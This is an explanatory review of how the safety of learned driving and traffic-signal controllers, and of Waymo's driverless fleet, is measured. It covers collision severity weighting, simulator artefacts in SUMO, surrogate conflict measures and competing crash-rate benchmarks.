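| Largest Delta-V | 14.80 m/s (33 mph) | 7.36 m/s (16 mph) |
| Share above 1 mph | 94.2% | 96.1% |
| Share above 5 mph | 61.6% | 56.9% |
| Share above 15 mph | 23.3% | 2.0% |

If the shares apply to all the collisions, human data reduced the number above 15 mph from roughly 50 to about one, a factor of about 40, while at-fault collisions as a whole fell by a factor of 3.4. The factor of 40 is uncertain because it rests on about one collision (2.0% of 62), and another 10,000 scenes could easily have produced none or four. Even four would be a large drop from 50, so the direction of the result is reliable.

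The likely cause is driving style. The version with human data drives more slowly, leaves larger gaps and yields more at junctions. The two versions have nearly the same distribution of Delta-V for gentle impacts and differ sharply only above 5 m/s.

Cornelisse and colleagues describe 15 mph as the point above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. That threshold is fairly low, since Wang's 2022 curve for all crash types gives an occupant about a 1% chance of a MAIS 3 or worse injury at 15 mph. The same curve gives 18% for the hardest collision of the version without human data and 1.4% for the hardest collision of the version with it.

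### The mean and the shares don't agree

The smallest mean that the first column allows comes from putting every collision at the bottom of its band. In metres per second, 15 mph is 6.706, 5 mph is 2.235 and 1 mph is 0.447, so

$$0.233 \times 6.706 + 0.383 \times 2.235 + 0.326 \times 0.447 = 2.56\ \text{m/s}$$

The reported mean of 2.10 m/s is impossibly low if the mean and the shares describe the same collisions. The second column is consistent, since its shares require a mean of at least 1.54 m/s and the reported mean is 1.78 m/s.

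The paper's definition of the metric doesn't resolve the problem. The metric is the Delta-V of the controlled car only, set to zero when the vehicles are already moving apart. Neither rule could produce a mean below the minimum, and the definition doesn't specify which collisions are included in the mean or the shares.

The shares don't fit the collision counts either. No whole number of collisions out of 213 gives 23.3%, but 20 out of 86 does, and so does 40 out of 172. Nor can 2.0% come from 62 collisions, though it matches one out of 51. The shares probably describe smaller groups than the counts do, and the mean may describe another group again. If so, the comparison above 15 mph is 20 or 40 collisions against one, which still strongly favours the version with human data. The means are best ignored until the researchers explain them.

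The definition uses the car's Delta-V even for collisions with pedestrians, so a typical car would have to hit someone at about 95 mph for the collision to count as above 5 mph. The severity table also leaves out cases where the car left the road, which human data made more common, at 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%. These cases may range from a wheel over a kerb to a crash into a wall, and the results don't separate them.

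### Adding up expected harm

A single figure can combine how often a controller crashes with how badly:

$$H = \sum_k r_k\, w_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the rate of collisions in severity class $k$, per mile or per scene, and $w_k$ is the harm assigned to one such collision. The weights could be injury probabilities, costs or a judgement about how many collisions with minor vehicle damage are as bad as one that breaks someone's leg. People disagree about the weights, so several sets are worth trying.

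The table below splits the two self-play controllers' collisions by severity. Its figures are the published shares multiplied by the collision counts. The classes range from the lightest (below 1 mph) to the heaviest (above 15 mph).

| Weights | Harm without human data | Harm with human data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 213 | 62 | 3.4 |
| 0, 1, 10, 100 | 5,850 | 490 | 12 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 50 | 1.2 | 40 |

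The version with human data does better in every row. It has fewer collisions in all four classes, so different weights would change only the size of its lead.

Counting road departures could reverse the ranking, though. Per 10,000 scenes, the version with human data leaves the road about 140 times and the other about 60 times. If all collisions have equal weight, the ranking reverses when an average departure does more than 1.9 times the harm of a collision. With the weights in the middle row, it reverses when an average departure has a weight above 67, or two-thirds that of a collision above 15 mph. An average departure seems unlikely to be that harmful, but recording the speed of each one would settle the question.

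### More collisions at lower speeds

In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) report a case where the weights do determine which method ranks first. During training, their method uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to judge how dangerous a scene looks, and the controller's reward depends on that judgement. They tested three separately trained copies of the controller on ten routes in CARLA, ending each episode at the first collision.

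In one experiment, the researchers removed the collision penalty from training and compared the result with their earlier method, VLM-RL, and with ChatScene-PPO, whose reward favours smooth driving. The last column shows the collision rate multiplied by the square of the average impact speed, since impact energy rises with the square of speed.

| Controller | Collisions per episode | Average impact speed | Rate × speed² |
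|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL | 0.20 | 0.69 km/h | 0.10 |
| VLM-RL | 0.13 | 4.59 km/h | 2.7 |
| ChatScene-PPO | 0.53 | 3.91 km/h | 8.1 |

VLM-RL has the fewest collisions of the three, but when collisions are weighted by speed squared, DriveVLM-RL does about 29 times less harm than VLM-RL. Any weight that rises faster than about the fourth root of speed produces the same reversal. The pattern also appears in the main experiment, which kept the collision penalty. There, DriveVLM-RL had 0.20 collisions at 1.75 km/h and VLM-RL had 0.10 at 10.09 km/h, or 0.6 and 10 after weighting by speed squared.

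The German curve for pedestrian deaths gives a risk of 0.11% at 0.69 km/h and 0.15% at 4.59 km/h. Weighting the collision rates by these risks instead puts VLM-RL slightly ahead again. But the curve gives a 0.1% risk of death even at a speed of zero, so using it for very slow impacts is little different from counting collisions, and it isn't a sensible weight at walking pace.

The evidence for either ranking is weak. The rates of 0.20 and 0.13 collisions per episode come from six and four collisions over 30 episodes. The impact speed also seems to be the tested car's own speed. If so, a motorcycle that hit the stopped car at 30 km/h would count as an impact at 0 km/h.

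Averaging collision speeds can also change which controller appears less harmful. In one of the towns where the controllers had not trained, VLM-RL had 0.03 collisions per episode at an average of 6.77 km/h, and DriveVLM-RL had 0.17 at 3.57 km/h. Multiplying each collision rate by the square of the average speed gives 1.4 for VLM-RL and 2.2 for DriveVLM-RL, so VLM-RL appears to do less harm. But VLM-RL's rate corresponds to one collision in 30 episodes, and its published average and spread (6.77 plus or minus 11.73) are what one crash at 20.3 km/h and two zeros would produce. The average apparently includes the two copies of VLM-RL that never crashed as if they had crashed at 0 km/h. Using only the crash at 20.3 km/h raises VLM-RL's score to about 14, so DriveVLM-RL does less harm by this measure.

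The 0.69 km/h average in the table may include a zero of the same kind. Even if the true average were three times as high, DriveVLM-RL's score would be 0.86, less than a third of VLM-RL's.

### Why milder collisions can mean more harm

The average severity of a controller's collisions depends on how many light ones it has. Suppose that, per million miles, three controllers each have ten collisions at 20 mph and different numbers at 2 mph. In the harm column, each 2 mph collision has a weight of 1 and each 20 mph collision has a weight of 100.

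| Controller | Light collisions | Hard collisions | Mean Delta-V | Harm per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 3.8 mph | 1,090 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 11 mph | 1,010 |
| C | 990 | 10 | 2.2 mph | 1,990 |

Controller B is controller A with 80 scrapes prevented. Its mean Delta-V is almost three times as high, and its share of hard collisions is 50% instead of 10%, even though nobody is worse off. Controller C has the lowest mean Delta-V but does the most harm.

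Cornelisse and colleagues bold the better value in each column of their table. For the share of collisions above 1 mph, they bold 94.2%, the value for the version without human data. Applied to the full counts, that share means about 200 such collisions, compared with about 60 for the version marked as worse.

Harm per mile avoids this problem because preventing any collision with a positive weight lowers it. Severity per collision describes only what happens once a crash has become unavoidable. That is useful for designing bumpers or emergency braking, but a passenger or regulator who wants to know the risk of a journey also needs the collision rate.

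Distance driven matters as much for weighted harm as for a plain collision count. In the main experiment by Huang and colleagues, the VLM-RM controller had no collisions, but it drove an average of only 3.6 metres per episode. RoboCLIP, which moved almost as little, looked far safer than DriveVLM-RL, with 0.03 collisions per episode compared with 0.20. Per kilometre, though, RoboCLIP had about nine collisions and DriveVLM-RL had about one.

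An average impact speed can also include moments without a collision. During training, Huang and colleagues averaged impact speed over every time step, counting steps without a collision as zero. A controller called ASAP-PPO scored 0.04 km/h on that measure, but 7.07 km/h in the final test. They warn in a caption that the two figures aren't comparable, yet in their discussion they cite the 0.04 km/h as evidence that ASAP-PPO's collisions are very gentle.

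### Training a controller on harm

Severity can also enter earlier, as part of the reward. In *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, from 2019, Horia Porav and Paul Newman of the University of Oxford trained two controllers to brake and steer when a crash was at most 1.5 seconds away. The first lost one point for every person involved in a collision, however hard the impact. The second lost points according to the estimated risk to each person. For pedestrians the estimate came from the German curve, and for car occupants it was

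$$P = \left(\frac{\Delta v}{71}\right)^4$$

with Delta-V in mph. Doubling Delta-V makes this penalty 16 times as large, so the controller gains a lot by slowing down before a crash it can't avoid. Under the flat penalty it gains nothing.

Porav and Newman tested two controllers, one with an injury-based penalty and one with a flat penalty, at three speeds and four times to collision. They estimated injury risk separately for pedestrians and occupants. The controllers differed in 13 of the 24 comparisons, and the one with the injury-based penalty did better in 11 of those 13. At 20 m/s and half a second from collision, the estimated risk of severe injury to pedestrians was 1.1% with the injury-based penalty, 2.5% with the flat penalty and 5.4% with straight-line braking alone.

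Both exceptions came at 30 m/s with half a second left, where the injury-based controller had the higher risk for pedestrians (3.5% against 2.9%) and for occupants (0.66% against 0.58%). The results have no margins of error, so these gaps could be due to chance. The test also somewhat favours the injury-based controller, because Porav and Newman trained it with the same formulas they used to score both controllers. Still, the experiment suggests that a controller trained to reduce injury tends to cause less of it than one trained only to avoid contact.

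*How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025) applies the idea to three cars in a row. The front car brakes as hard as it can, and so does the last one after a short delay. A learned controller chooses how the middle car brakes. The middle car hits the one in front if it brakes too gently and is hit from behind if it brakes too hard. The harm to each vehicle in a collision is the square of the relative speed, multiplied by the other vehicle's share of their combined mass. The two shares add up to one, so the total harm from a collision is the relative speed squared, and mass affects only how that harm is divided between the two vehicles.

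With this measure, two collisions at 4 m/s score 32 and one at 6 m/s scores 36. A controller that minimises harm would choose the two collisions, which would be a failure if we compared only the number of collisions.

Other rewards vary the collision penalty by who is hit. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) deducts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The penalties don't depend on speed, so knocking someone over at 50 km/h carries the same penalty as brushing against them at 5 km/h. Leaving the road also carries a 15-point penalty.

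### How often researchers report severity

Many recent studies still count collisions without grading their severity. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reports that its method cut collisions from 117 to 97 on 220 routes, or from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre. The rate fell faster than the count because the car drove further. These figures don't show whether the 20 avoided collisions were minor or severe. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) records collisions with other vehicles as a yes or no.

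When researchers report severity, they usually give a single average. *CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a generator that steers another vehicle into the tested car, and reports the collision rate and the mean relative speed at impact. Of three rule-based planners, the best crashed in 36.1% of scenes at a mean of 2.6 m/s, and the worst in 51.6% at 3.3 m/s. The worst planner had both the higher rate and the higher speed, so the weight given to each hardly matters when comparing the two. But the generator targets a minimum closing speed, from 1 m/s for side impacts to 7 m/s for head-on ones, so the average speed partly reflects the test and not just the planner.

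*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) reports the median impact speed only for frontal collisions, which leaves out rear-end collisions, an important side effect of its emergency braking. Without emergency braking, the car had an at-fault collision in 35 of 150 scenes. With it, nine of those 35 scenes still ended in an at-fault collision, and in 11 others another vehicle hit the car from behind. Those 11 scenes count as successes if only at-fault collisions are tallied, so neither measure reflects any harm they did.

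"Severity" can also refer to how difficult a collision is to avoid, rather than how much harm it does. Xiao and colleagues sort their generated collisions into easy, medium and hard tiers by how strongly the reference driver would have to brake. A collision in the easy tier could still kill someone if the tested car didn't brake at all.

Of these nine studies from 2025 and 2026, only the one by Cornelisse and colleagues sorts its collisions into Delta-V bands. The sample is too small and too loosely chosen to estimate how common the practice is across the field. Each study could publish the impact speed, direction and type of road user for every collision in one small file, and readers could then weight the collisions as they prefer.

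## Measuring the safety of learned traffic controllers

A learned controller that times traffic lights or meters a motorway ramp doesn't drive a vehicle, so researchers count collisions by place, either as crashes per year at a junction or as crashes per million vehicle-miles on a network. The network is usually the better unit because a signal that clears its queue quickly may only lengthen the queue at the next junction, and rear-end crashes can move there too.

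Crash counts for traffic controllers also need to be compared with exposure, the number of cars passing through. If a controller gets 20% more cars through a junction and crashes rise by 10%, the junction has more crashes per year but fewer per car. Fault rules help very little in judging a controller, because if it cuts the yellow light short and causes a rear-end crash, most rules still blame the driver behind.

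Crashes at any one junction are also rare. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, studied five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England. Police recorded an average of between 0.33 and 2.67 crashes between vehicles per year at each junction in 2021–2023. For a junction with three crashes in those three years, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year. If a new controller doubled the true rate there, three more years of records might not show the increase. Researchers therefore do much of their testing in simulation.

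### Why SUMO's drivers seldom crash

SUMO is a widely used open-source traffic simulator. Its default drivers choose a speed from which they could still stop if the car ahead braked. Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO’s Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, give the condition behind this:

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + v\tau \le \frac{V^2}{2B} + g$$

Here $v$ is the follower's speed, $V$ the leader's, $b$ and $B$ are their braking rates, $\tau$ is the follower's minimum time gap and $g$ is the distance between the cars. If both brake equally hard, the highest safe speed is

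$$v_{\text{safe}} = -b\tau + \sqrt{(b\tau)^2 + V^2 + 2bg}$$

If the leader is 15 m ahead at 10 m/s, both cars can brake at 4.5 m/s² (SUMO's default for cars), and the time gap is one second, the follower may drive at no more than 11.5 m/s. SUMO's current code adjusts the formula for its time steps, but the purpose is the same. A driver who starts from a safe position and reacts within the time gap never hits the car ahead. Erdmann and Wagner call this absence of collisions "a show-stopper" for modelling traffic safety.

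The collision settings add further problems. According to SUMO's *Safety*, a page of the simulator's documentation, the defaults work like this:

| Event in the simulation | What SUMO does by default |
|---|---|
| The gap to the car ahead in the lane falls below the set minimum, normally 2.5 m | Registers a collision, even without contact |
| Two cars overlap inside a junction | Registers nothing unless the user switches on a separate check |
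| A car hits a pedestrian | Issues a warning |
| A car runs into the one ahead | Moves the rear car to the next stretch of its route, so the crash doesn't block the road |

A zero collision count can therefore be an artefact of SUMO's settings. With the junction check off, a controller could give green to two crossing streams at once, and SUMO would not count the crashes inside the junction. With the check on, a zero count rules out some gross errors, since a yellow phase that is too short can cause rear-end collisions even among SUMO's careful drivers. A count above zero can also mislead. Jakob (2021) notes in *Safety*, a reply on SUMO's mailing list, that errors in the simulated map or bugs in the model sometimes produce junction collisions.

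Liu and colleagues simulated each of the five Leeds junctions for five separate hours and had no crashes with either of two rule-based driver models. Lifelike drivers would almost certainly have had none either, because at the recorded crash rates, five hours at each junction should produce about 0.003 crashes in total.

### A historical example from 2019

In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) trained a controller for one car on a three-lane motorway, rather than a traffic controller. The SUMO simulator drove all the other cars. They switched off SUMO's safety mechanisms only for the car with the learned controller and ran 100 one-minute scenarios in each of four conditions.

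On its own, the learned controller had a collision rate of 2–4%. Hand-written safety rules blocked risky lane changes and made the car brake when it closed in too fast. These rules cut the collision rate to zero and reduced the car's average speed by less than 1%. SUMO's built-in drivers also had no collisions in any condition.

The zero for SUMO's drivers doesn't measure their skill, because their model rules out such crashes. The zero for the learned car with rules is better evidence, but only for traffic in which everyone else drives by a collision-avoiding formula. Some of the 2–4% counted as collisions may also have been close approaches. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019), an earlier version of the work, uses a reward that treats coming closer than a minimum safe distance as a collision, and SUMO's default 2.5 m rule has a similar effect.

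### Time to collision and post-encroachment time

Since simulated crashes are either missing or artificial, researchers count conflicts, which are near misses in which two road users would probably collide if neither reacted. Surrogate safety measures express how near the miss was. For a car closing in on a slower one, time to collision (TTC) is

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{speed difference}}$$

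For crossing paths, SUMO's *SSM Device*, the documentation of its conflict logger, defines TTC as the second car's distance to the crossing area divided by its speed. This applies only if the first car would still be in the area when the second arrived. Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between the first car leaving the area and the second entering it:

$$\text{PET} = t_{\text{second enters}} - t_{\text{first leaves}}$$

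Suppose car A turns left and will clear the crossing area in 2.5 seconds. Car B approaches from the opposite direction at 12 m/s and is 24 m away, so it would arrive in 2.0 seconds, while A is still there. The time to collision (TTC) is 2.0 seconds. B brakes and enters the area at 3.3 seconds, so the post-encroachment time (PET) is 0.8 seconds.

Now suppose B starts 36 m away and doesn't brake. It arrives after 3.0 seconds, by which time A has gone, so the TTC is undefined. But the PET is only 0.5 seconds, a closer miss than before. A study that uses only one of these measures will miss some conflicts, because TTC is calculated by assuming nobody reacts, while PET is measured from what actually happened.

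PET isn't defined when one car follows another, so it can't measure the rear-end conflicts that signals can cause. The conflict count also depends on the threshold. By default, SUMO logs a conflict when TTC falls below 3 seconds, whereas Liu and colleagues treat 1.5 seconds as the usual limit for a serious conflict. The left turn above counts as a conflict only under SUMO's threshold. SUMO's logger also leaves out pedestrians and sideways conflicts between neighbouring lanes.

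Neither measure shows how bad the crash would have been. A car creeping towards a queue and a car speeding towards a left-turner can have the same TTC. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, a 2009 brief, describes conflict-analysis software that estimates the Delta-V each conflict would have produced if it had ended in a crash. Analysts can then weight conflicts by the likely injury. When the agency compared 11 pairs of road designs, the design with more conflicts often had milder ones, so which design ranks as safer can depend on the weights.

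### From conflicts to estimated crashes

The simplest way to estimate crashes from simulated conflicts is to divide the number of conflicts by a fixed ratio. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) compares simulated conflicts at 83 junctions in British Columbia with insurance claims and reports about 20,000 conflicts per crash. But that ratio is specific to one simulator. When the same morning peak at one junction was modelled in four simulators, they produced 85, 271, 427 and 2,178 conflicts. The change from the morning peak to the evening peak also differed between simulators, with conflicts falling by 45% in the first and 72% in the third.

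Extreme value methods estimate the ratio from the conflicts themselves. They treat crashes as the far end of a continuous range, in which ordinary encounters are common and close calls are rare:

1. Record the lowest TTC in each encounter and put a minus sign in front, so that higher values are more dangerous.
2. Choose a threshold $u$, such as −1.5 seconds, and keep only the conflicts above it.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extremes, which has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$.
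4. Extend the curve to a TTC of zero, which means contact. The chance that one of these conflicts is a crash is

$$R = \left(1 - \frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

5. Multiply $R$ by the number of such conflicts in a year.

With threshold $u = -1.5$, scale $\sigma = 0.4$ and shape $\xi = -0.20$, about one conflict in 1,000 is a crash. Changing $\xi$ to $-0.25$ lowers this to one in 65,000. At $\xi = -0.27$, the curve ends before it reaches contact, so the estimate is zero. Real fits vary far more than this. In five repeated simulations of one Leeds junction, Liu and colleagues fitted values of $\xi$ ranging from −0.42 to −0.04.

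The researchers applied the method to two kinds of simulated traffic. With SUMO's rule-based drivers, it gave invalid or zero predictions at every junction, though the researchers left the driver settings at their defaults, whereas earlier studies had first tuned such models to the site. The second kind came from a learned model trained on over 1,000 hours of real driving. Averaged over the five runs, the predictions from this traffic fell within the 95% interval of the recorded crash rate at all five junctions. When the researchers pooled the runs before fitting, the predictions fell within the interval at only three junctions.

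The five-out-of-five result is weaker evidence than it looks because the intervals are so wide that a guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all of them. However, the method gave its highest prediction, 4.25 crashes a year, to the junction with the most recorded crashes, 2.67 a year.

The published calculation also differs from the last step above because it multiplies $R$ by the number of simulated periods in a year and leaves out the number of conflicts. A signal controller that doubled the conflicts without making them any closer would therefore get the same crash estimate. The calculation also treats all 8,760 hours of the year as if they were like one morning rush hour.

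Counting the learned model's own crashes worked much worse. The model produced 27 crashes in five simulated hours at one junction (about 47,000 a year), one at another and none at the other three. Its training data contained few or no crashes to learn from.

In *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020) simulated a single automated car among aggressive drivers, so that crashes happened often, and then weighted each crash by how common such driving is in reality. If half the simulated drivers but only one in 1,000 real drivers have a dangerous style, each crash that style causes counts as 0.002 crashes. The same correction could work for a traffic controller, but it would need good data on how often people drive that way.

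### How well conflicts predict crashes

Across the 83 junctions, conflicts explained 41% of the variation in crashes (R² = 0.41), while a model that used only daily traffic volume explained 68%. The conflict method was at a disadvantage because the simulation covered only the morning peak and produced too few crossing conflicts. But busy junctions have more conflicts and more crashes, so some of the 41% probably reflects traffic volume alone.

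Traffic volume can't distinguish between two signal controllers at the same junction with the same traffic. Conflict counts might, but a correlation between conflicts and crashes across junctions doesn't prove that a controller that reduces conflicts at one junction will also reduce crashes there. Testing that would require crash records from many junctions before and after a change of controller. Until those records are available, conflict counts are reasonable evidence that one controller is safer than another in a given simulator, but poor evidence of how many crashes would happen under either.

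### Delay and safety in learned signal control

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) rewards a learned signal controller only for reducing delay. The study also gives every left turn its own green phase and leaves out right turns, which removes many of the conflicts between vehicles before training starts.

*Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures waiting time and conflicts at pedestrian crossings between junctions. At crossings without signals, right-of-way conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians rose from 1.8 to 28.1 as demand increased from half to 2.5 times the normal level. Conflicts rose nearly 16-fold while demand rose fivefold, so the conflict rate per road user also depends on how busy the road is. The learned signals kept the protection of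 a signalled crossing, with waits similar to those at crossings without signals. In one comparison, waits were 65% shorter than with fixed-time signals.

There was no trade-off between delay and pedestrian safety in that experiment. But the learned controller changed the lights 284 times, compared with 54 for the fixed-time signals. Each change to red makes some drivers brake, which can cause rear-end conflicts between cars, and a count of right-of-way conflicts with pedestrians doesn't include those.

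In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested how well traffic signal controllers perform when the goal changes after training. They trained two types of controller on their usual rewards, then scored them on different objectives in a second simulated environment. One objective gave extra weight to safety, measured by conflicts based on time-to-collision (TTC). On all ten road networks and under every objective, the controllers did worse than one trained directly on the new goal. Of three correction methods, only the one that estimated the new weights and retrained the controller improved results. The usual rewards therefore didn't fully capture safety, but the combined score doesn't show how many extra conflicts resulted.

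Conflicts can fall substantially when the reward includes safety. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025), automated cars receive warnings of possible conflicts and decide whether to enter a junction or wait. With 90% of the cars automated, a share few roads will reach soon, the conflict rate was 2.85%, compared with 20.58% for an earlier learned method.

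### Smoothing traffic with a few cars

A small number of automated cars can also calm the traffic behind them by holding a steady speed through stop-and-go waves. In November 2022, researchers tested learned speed controllers in 100 cars in ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, the highway where a learned controller later set speed limits. The researchers handled safety mainly by limiting what the controllers could do. Each car had a person at the wheel, and the learned controller only chose settings for the car's own adaptive cruise control, which still maintained the distance to the car ahead.

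A test in which 100 cars each drive 500 miles can't establish a crash rate. The fleet would cover 50,000 miles, and at the national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, the expected number of crashed vehicles is about 0.17. Counting only the fleet's crashes would also miss any rear-end crashes that the controller prevented or caused far back in the traffic. Simulations can miss these effects too. Makantasis and colleagues found that the average speed of all traffic rose by 5% when 10% of the simulated cars were automated, but they measured no other effect on traffic as a whole. Roadside cameras could record the gaps and speeds of the cars behind the fleet, and researchers could then compare conflicts per vehicle-mile with the controllers on and off.

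## Comparing a driverless fleet with human drivers

Two groups have compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. Both used federal crash reports, but their methods differ. Waymo publishes running totals on its website, and Teoh and colleagues published an outside count for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in July 2026. All rates below are in crashed vehicles per million miles.

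| | Waymo's count | The Institute's count |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 50 million |
| Police-reportable crashes | Not among the headline results | 1.28 against 4.06 (68% lower) |
| Crashes with any injury | 0.67 against 3.77 (82% lower) | 0.28 against 1.49 (81% lower) |
| Crashes with an airbag deployed | 0.29 against 1.61 (82% lower) | Not compared |
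| Crashes with serious injury or death | 0.01 against 0.21 (95% lower) | Not compared |

Waymo's June figures were still the latest in early December 2026. The company usually publishes about three months after a period ends, so figures up to September should follow soon. Over 271 million miles, Waymo had about 182 injury crashes. Human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance, so Waymo avoided an estimated 841. Loupia (2026), covering the June release for the French site Clubic in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, gave the 841 in the headline as injuries rather than injury crashes. The serious-injury result is based on far fewer events, three crashes compared with about 58 predicted from the human rate.

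### How Waymo makes its comparison

1. Waymo takes its own federal crash reports and keeps those in which a driverless car was in traffic and took part in the impact. A crash counts as an injury crash if anyone in it was reportedly hurt, inside or outside the Waymo car.
2. It divides the count by its driverless mileage.
3. For human drivers, it takes police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and keeps only passenger vehicles. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, developed these human benchmarks.
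4. It raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that the police never hear about.
5. It weights the human rates by where its own cars drive.

The fourth step relies on an NHTSA study of crashes in 2019 by Blincoe and colleagues (2023), which estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If so, the police record only 68% of them, and the corrected rate is

$$\frac{\text{recorded rate}}{1 - 0.32} \approx 1.47 \times \text{recorded rate}$$

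Waymo's page gives the study's estimate of the share of property-damage-only crashes that go unreported as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. The second figure is probably a misprint for 59.7%, since the page's two figures for injury crashes, 32% and 31.9%, differ only by rounding. None of the headline results uses the property-damage figure.

The injury correction is uncertain because it applies a national estimate to individual cities, and Waymo gives no margin of error. But the Institute's work suggests the correction isn't too large. Under Teoh and colleagues' reasonable-person test, 34 of the 75 Level 4 crashes (45%) with a minor, moderate or serious injury would probably have gone unreported.

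The fifth step divides each city into cells of about half a square mile. If $m_i$ is Waymo's mileage in cell $i$, $M$ its total mileage, $c_i$ the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes there and $v_i$ the human mileage, the benchmark is

$$B = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{M} \cdot \frac{c_i}{v_i}$$

Suppose people have 10 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown, for an average of 3.6. If a robotaxi fleet does half its driving downtown, its human benchmark is 6, the rate people would have if they drove where the robotaxis do. In release notes covering data up to July 2024, Waymo (2025) reports that weighting the benchmarks by where the fleet drives raised the injury benchmark by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84, and the airbag benchmark by 18%. The weighting is sensible for a taxi service, though it can't distinguish a busy main road from a quiet side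 street in the same map cell.

### How the Institute makes its comparison

Waymo corrects for unreported human crashes by raising the human crash rate. The Institute instead excludes Waymo crashes that a human driver probably wouldn't have reported.

1. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates and non-crashes from the federal reports and judged the rest by the reasonable-person test. Of 159 crashes that passed as "yes" or "maybe", 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.
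2. They took Waymo's driverless mileage for 2021–2024 from a paper by the company's researchers.
3. For human drivers, they used police records from Arizona, California and Texas, limited to the urbanized areas and years in which Waymo operated. They excluded interstates and freeways, but kept all types of vehicle.
4. They took human mileage for the same areas and road types from the Federal Highway Administration. It came to 222 billion miles.

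The overall human rate of 4.06 is not corrected for underreporting or weighted by where Waymo drives. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there makes little difference. Human drivers would have had about 192 crashes, and Waymo's 64 are still 67% fewer.

The subjective judgements matter more. Teoh and colleagues checked theirs by looking for signs of police involvement in the federal reports. They found them for 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 68% of the "yes" crashes. They conclude that their method probably overstates how many Level 4 crashes reach the police, but the totals don't support this. The "not reportable" group had 577 crashes, so 16% is about 92 crashes. Adding the other two groups gives about 180 crashes with police involvement, compared with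 the 159 that the researchers counted. The figure of 180 may be too high, because the police may attend a robotaxi's scrape without filing a report. Raising Waymo's rate in proportion to the higher count would make it 64% lower than the human rate instead of 68%.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar written test to the crash accounts. The model classed 26.8% of them as reportable or maybe reportable, compared with the Institute's 21.6%. Applying the same adjustment to Waymo's rate gives a 61% reduction.

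The Institute's figure of an 81% reduction in injury crashes also leaves out seven Waymo crashes in which it was unknown whether anyone was hurt, or how badly. That is half as many as Waymo's 14 confirmed injury crashes. Counting the unknown cases as injury crashes for both Waymo and human drivers gives a 75% reduction.

### Why the San Francisco baselines differ fivefold

In San Francisco, Waymo compares itself with human drivers who have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The Institute's figure for human drivers there is 1.27. Removing Waymo's underreporting adjustment shows where the two methods really disagree:

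| City | Waymo's benchmark | Without the underreporting adjustment | The Institute's human rate | Remaining ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.0 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 | 1.0 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 | 1.6 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 | 3.6 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the adjustment accounts for the whole gap, so either location weighting changes little there or another difference cancels out its effect. In San Francisco, the human crash rate in Waymo's data is still 3.6 times the rate in the Institute's data after the adjustment.

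The years covered explain little of this difference. Waymo's 2025 data files label the human benchmark "2022", and the Institute's San Francisco rate for 2022 was 1.39, only 9% above its average for the whole period.

Location weighting probably explains more of the gap. In the 2024 figures, it raised Waymo's injury benchmark by 29% across its cities. If the effect in San Francisco was about the same, the period and the weighting together leave a 2.5-fold gap unexplained.

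Most of that difference is probably due to the areas covered. The Institute counts the whole urbanized area as San Francisco, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's service during the study period stayed roughly within San Francisco County. The city's dense streets have more pedestrians, cyclists and junctions per mile than the suburbs. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the county and the urbanized area overlap much more, which would explain why the rates agree there.

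Errors in the California records could also contribute to the gap. Many crashes had no map coordinates, so Teoh and colleagues matched them to the urbanized area by place name. Any crash they missed would lower the measured human rate. But the Los Angeles data come from the same state records and show no unexplained gap, so such errors are unlikely to be the main cause.

Researchers could check the area explanation with the human crash counts and mileage that Waymo publishes for each cell. Adding up the cells in San Francisco County would give an unweighted county rate. A rate close to 3.5 before the underreporting adjustment would support the explanation. Until someone does this, the factor of 2.5 is only what the other causes don't explain.

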